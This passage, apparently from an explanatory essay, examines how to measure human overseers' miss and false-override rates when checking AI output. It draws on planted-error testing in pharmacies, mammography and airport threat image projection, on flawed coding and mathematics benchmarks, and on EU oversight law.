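If an overseer misses none, 59 cases are enough to rule out a 5 per cent miss rate, but one miss raises the number needed to 93. An overseer who misses 12 out of 60 has a measured miss rate of 20 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 12 to 32 per cent.

The false-override rate often needs a larger sample, because even a low rate can do a lot of damage. To show that the overseer in the earlier example is below the break-even rate of 1.6 per cent, we would need 182 correct outputs without a single false override. An overseer with a true rate of 1 per cent is good enough, but would have only a 16 per cent chance of passing that test. A test that such an overseer would pass 80 per cent of the time needs roughly 2,100 correct outputs. Normal work easily produces that many, but somebody has to verify that they are correct,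 perhaps through a random audit.

All these calculations assume that the planted errors resemble the faults that matter. Catching 60 misplaced decimal points is no evidence that a pharmacist would notice if the AI system entered the wrong drug.

### People miss more faults when faults are rare

A test in which half the outputs are faulty can make an overseer look much better than they are in normal work, where faults are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, warned that rarity leads to "disturbingly inaccurate performance" in tasks such as looking for knives in luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50 to 1 per cent increased the miss rate fourfold. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract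 the effects of low prevalence*, report that people can miss 30 to 40 per cent of targets that appear in only 1 or 2 per cent of trials.

Evans and colleagues tested this with real mammograms. Several months after planting the cases in the clinic, they had six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session. Planting had raised the share of mammograms with cancer in the clinic only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, but in the laboratory the share was 50 per cent.

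| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible to someone who expected them. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that no patient's health was at stake and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would have led to fewer misses there than in the laboratory.

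Radiologists who see little cancer may require stronger evidence before reporting it. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes this as the general finding, since rarity reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. A higher threshold may not explain the whole difference here. If the radiologists had only raised their threshold, the rise in misses from 12 to 30 per cent should have come with a drop in false positives from 27 to about 10 per cent, but they fell only to 20. Chance could explain much of that gap, because there were only 50 normal mammograms. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, as people often do when targets are rare.

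An overseer's error rate may depend on how rare each kind of fault is, as well as how rare faults are overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found only 27 per cent of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent of those that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. An overseer who regularly catches wrong doses could therefore still miss a wrong drug if the machine almost never makes that mistake.

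### Planting errors can change the miss rate

Planted errors make faults more common, so the test itself may help the overseer notice them. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. In the ordinary version, 10 per cent of 250 displays contained a T. In another version, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, which raised the share to 25 per cent. They told the students afterwards where the T was in these added displays.

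The students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, while false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment, they looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the added displays contained it. Becker and colleagues conclude that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

A pharmacy that plants many misplaced decimal points may therefore make its pharmacist better at spotting them and little else. The miss rate it measures would apply only to similar errors, and only while the planting continues. That could be a reason to plant errors permanently, though other safeguards may work just as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, for example, found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

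Overseers may also work more carefully because they know somebody is testing them. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment by Miyazaki in which filming people during a search improved their detection overall but did not remove the extra misses on rare targets. Hiding when planted errors will appear and what they look like can stop overseers from treating test cases differently, but it can't show how they would behave without any tests.

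### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted errors for years. In *threat image projection* (TIP), software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1 to 4 per cent of them. The screener presses a button to report a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture.

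Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To find out how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, they measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance.

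About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the test was hard enough. That is adequate for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. If a test has reliability *r*₁, a test *k* times as long should have:

r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

By this formula, 200 images would give a reliability of 0.82, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390. The screeners averaged 345 images in six months.

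The test became less informative as scores improved. In the first half-year, 93 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but in the last it took 189, because most screeners were catching nearly everything and differed less from one another. They may have become better at the job or just more familiar with the pictures, since the airport could replace as few as a tenth of them in a year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

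Screeners who noticed more of the fictional threats also noticed more real ones. The airport regularly sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found these in 79 per cent of 1,184 such covert tests. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 per cent higher for each increase of one standard deviation in a screener's TIP hit rate.

However, screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Earlier research found that about a third of planted images at one airport looked unrealistic, which could make them easier to spot. If screeners catch 90 per cent of planted images but only 79 per cent of real items, the measured miss rate is 10 per cent when the true rate is 21 per cent. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking them over time, than for estimating how many weapons get through.

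The average screener in the study faced only two or three covert tests in four years, far too few to judge one person. But a few hundred across the workforce are enough to measure how much easier the planted images are than the covert tests. An organisation that oversees AI could make the same comparison by saving the AI's real mistakes, particularly those that reached customers, and occasionally planting them in the queue.

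The airport's system did not measure false alarms. It counted the bags that screeners rejected, but many of those had other problems, such as too much liquid. Airports can measure false alarms by inserting complete images of harmless bags as well as dangerous ones. The pharmacy's test includes verified correct entries for the same reason.

### When the overseer cannot establish the right answer

The pharmacy can settle a doubtful dose by calling the prescriber, but someone checking a large computer program or an advanced mathematical argument written by AI may have no one to ask for the right answer. Other reviewers could help, though statistical methods that estimate error rates from reviewers' disagreements fail when the reviewers make the same mistakes. Organisations therefore often use automated tests, formal proofs or prepared answer keys as the reference standard.

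Automated instruments can be wrong. Proof-checking software can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Code tests check only what their writers thought to include, and they may require details that nobody asked for.

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how common such problems can be. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a widely used set of 500 programming problems that experts had screened for faults. OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. That percentage does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems the model had trouble with. If the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16 per cent of the total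 would be flawed.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so neither count includes any faults among the other 445. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were impossible to solve.

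These faults would affect an overseer's two error rates in different ways.

| Fault in the test | Overseer's correct decision | How the test scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails code that works | Accept the code | Miss |
| Passes incomplete code | Override the machine | False override |

When the machine makes few mistakes, even a small error rate in the reference standard can badly distort the overseer's estimated miss rate. Suppose again that a machine gets 20 of 1,000 programs wrong, and that the tests reject all 20 but also reject 2 per cent of the 980 correct programs. The tests will then reject about 40 programs, about half of them correct, so an overseer who made no mistakes would seem to miss about half the faults.

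Answer keys by leading experts can have similar problems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the difficult problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had alerted Epoch AI to fatal errors in about a third of the problems. An update in June addressed errors in 42 per cent of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

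Planting errors avoids part of this difficulty, because it is easier to break a program than to find out whether it is already broken. A tester who deletes a necessary security check from a program knows it has at least that fault and, even without a complete answer key, can check whether the overseer notices it. But people can only plant faults they understand, and an advanced AI system may make mistakes that nobody has thought of.

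The false-override rate is harder to measure this way because it requires outputs known to be faultless. Radiology has the same problem. Wolfe notes that it is surprisingly difficult to get a group of radiologists to agree that a chest X-ray shows nothing suspicious. When nobody can certify an output as faultless, a tester can still ask the overseer to explain each override and check whether the alleged fault is real.

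### What the law requires of overseers

Governments often require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that such policies assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, when the vast majority of research suggests they cannot. In Green's view, this assumption creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and policymakers avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do.

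*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the evidence as mixed and points to cases where operators did catch a system's errors. Results from experiments on people working with AI also vary by task. But even if Green is right about most overseers, a hospital needs to know how often its own staff catch its own software's errors, which it could measure with a planted-error test.

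Researchers have used signal detection theory to define effective oversight more precisely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) asks whether overseers can notice the relevant signs of a problem and distinguish them from other signs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI system's recommendation can change how much evidence a person requires before deciding, and therefore the kinds of errors they make, even when overall performance looks the same. Neither paper sets an acceptable error rate, which would depend on the machine and the harm each mistake causes.

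Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, watch for signs of malfunction, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, the article requires at least two people to confirm a match separately, but it sets no maximum miss rate or false-override rate for any overseer.

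These requirements do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The leasing industry association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems embedded in products.

Aviation security also attaches consequences to a measured rate. Buser and colleagues report that the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate on planted images falls below a threshold. Becker and colleagues report that screeners in the United States must take remedial training if their monthly performance falls below a set standard. A month may be too short to judge an individual fairly. Screeners at the European airport averaged about 58 planted images a month, so a measured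 hit rate of 80 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from 68 to 88 per cent.

A hit rate also does not count false alarms, so a screener who reported a threat in every bag would score 100 per cent. If a regulator required AI overseers to catch at least 80 per cent of planted errors and nothing else, the overseer who raised the number of mistakes from 20 to 53 would pass. The regulator would also need to limit false overrides, and tighten that limit as the machine improved.
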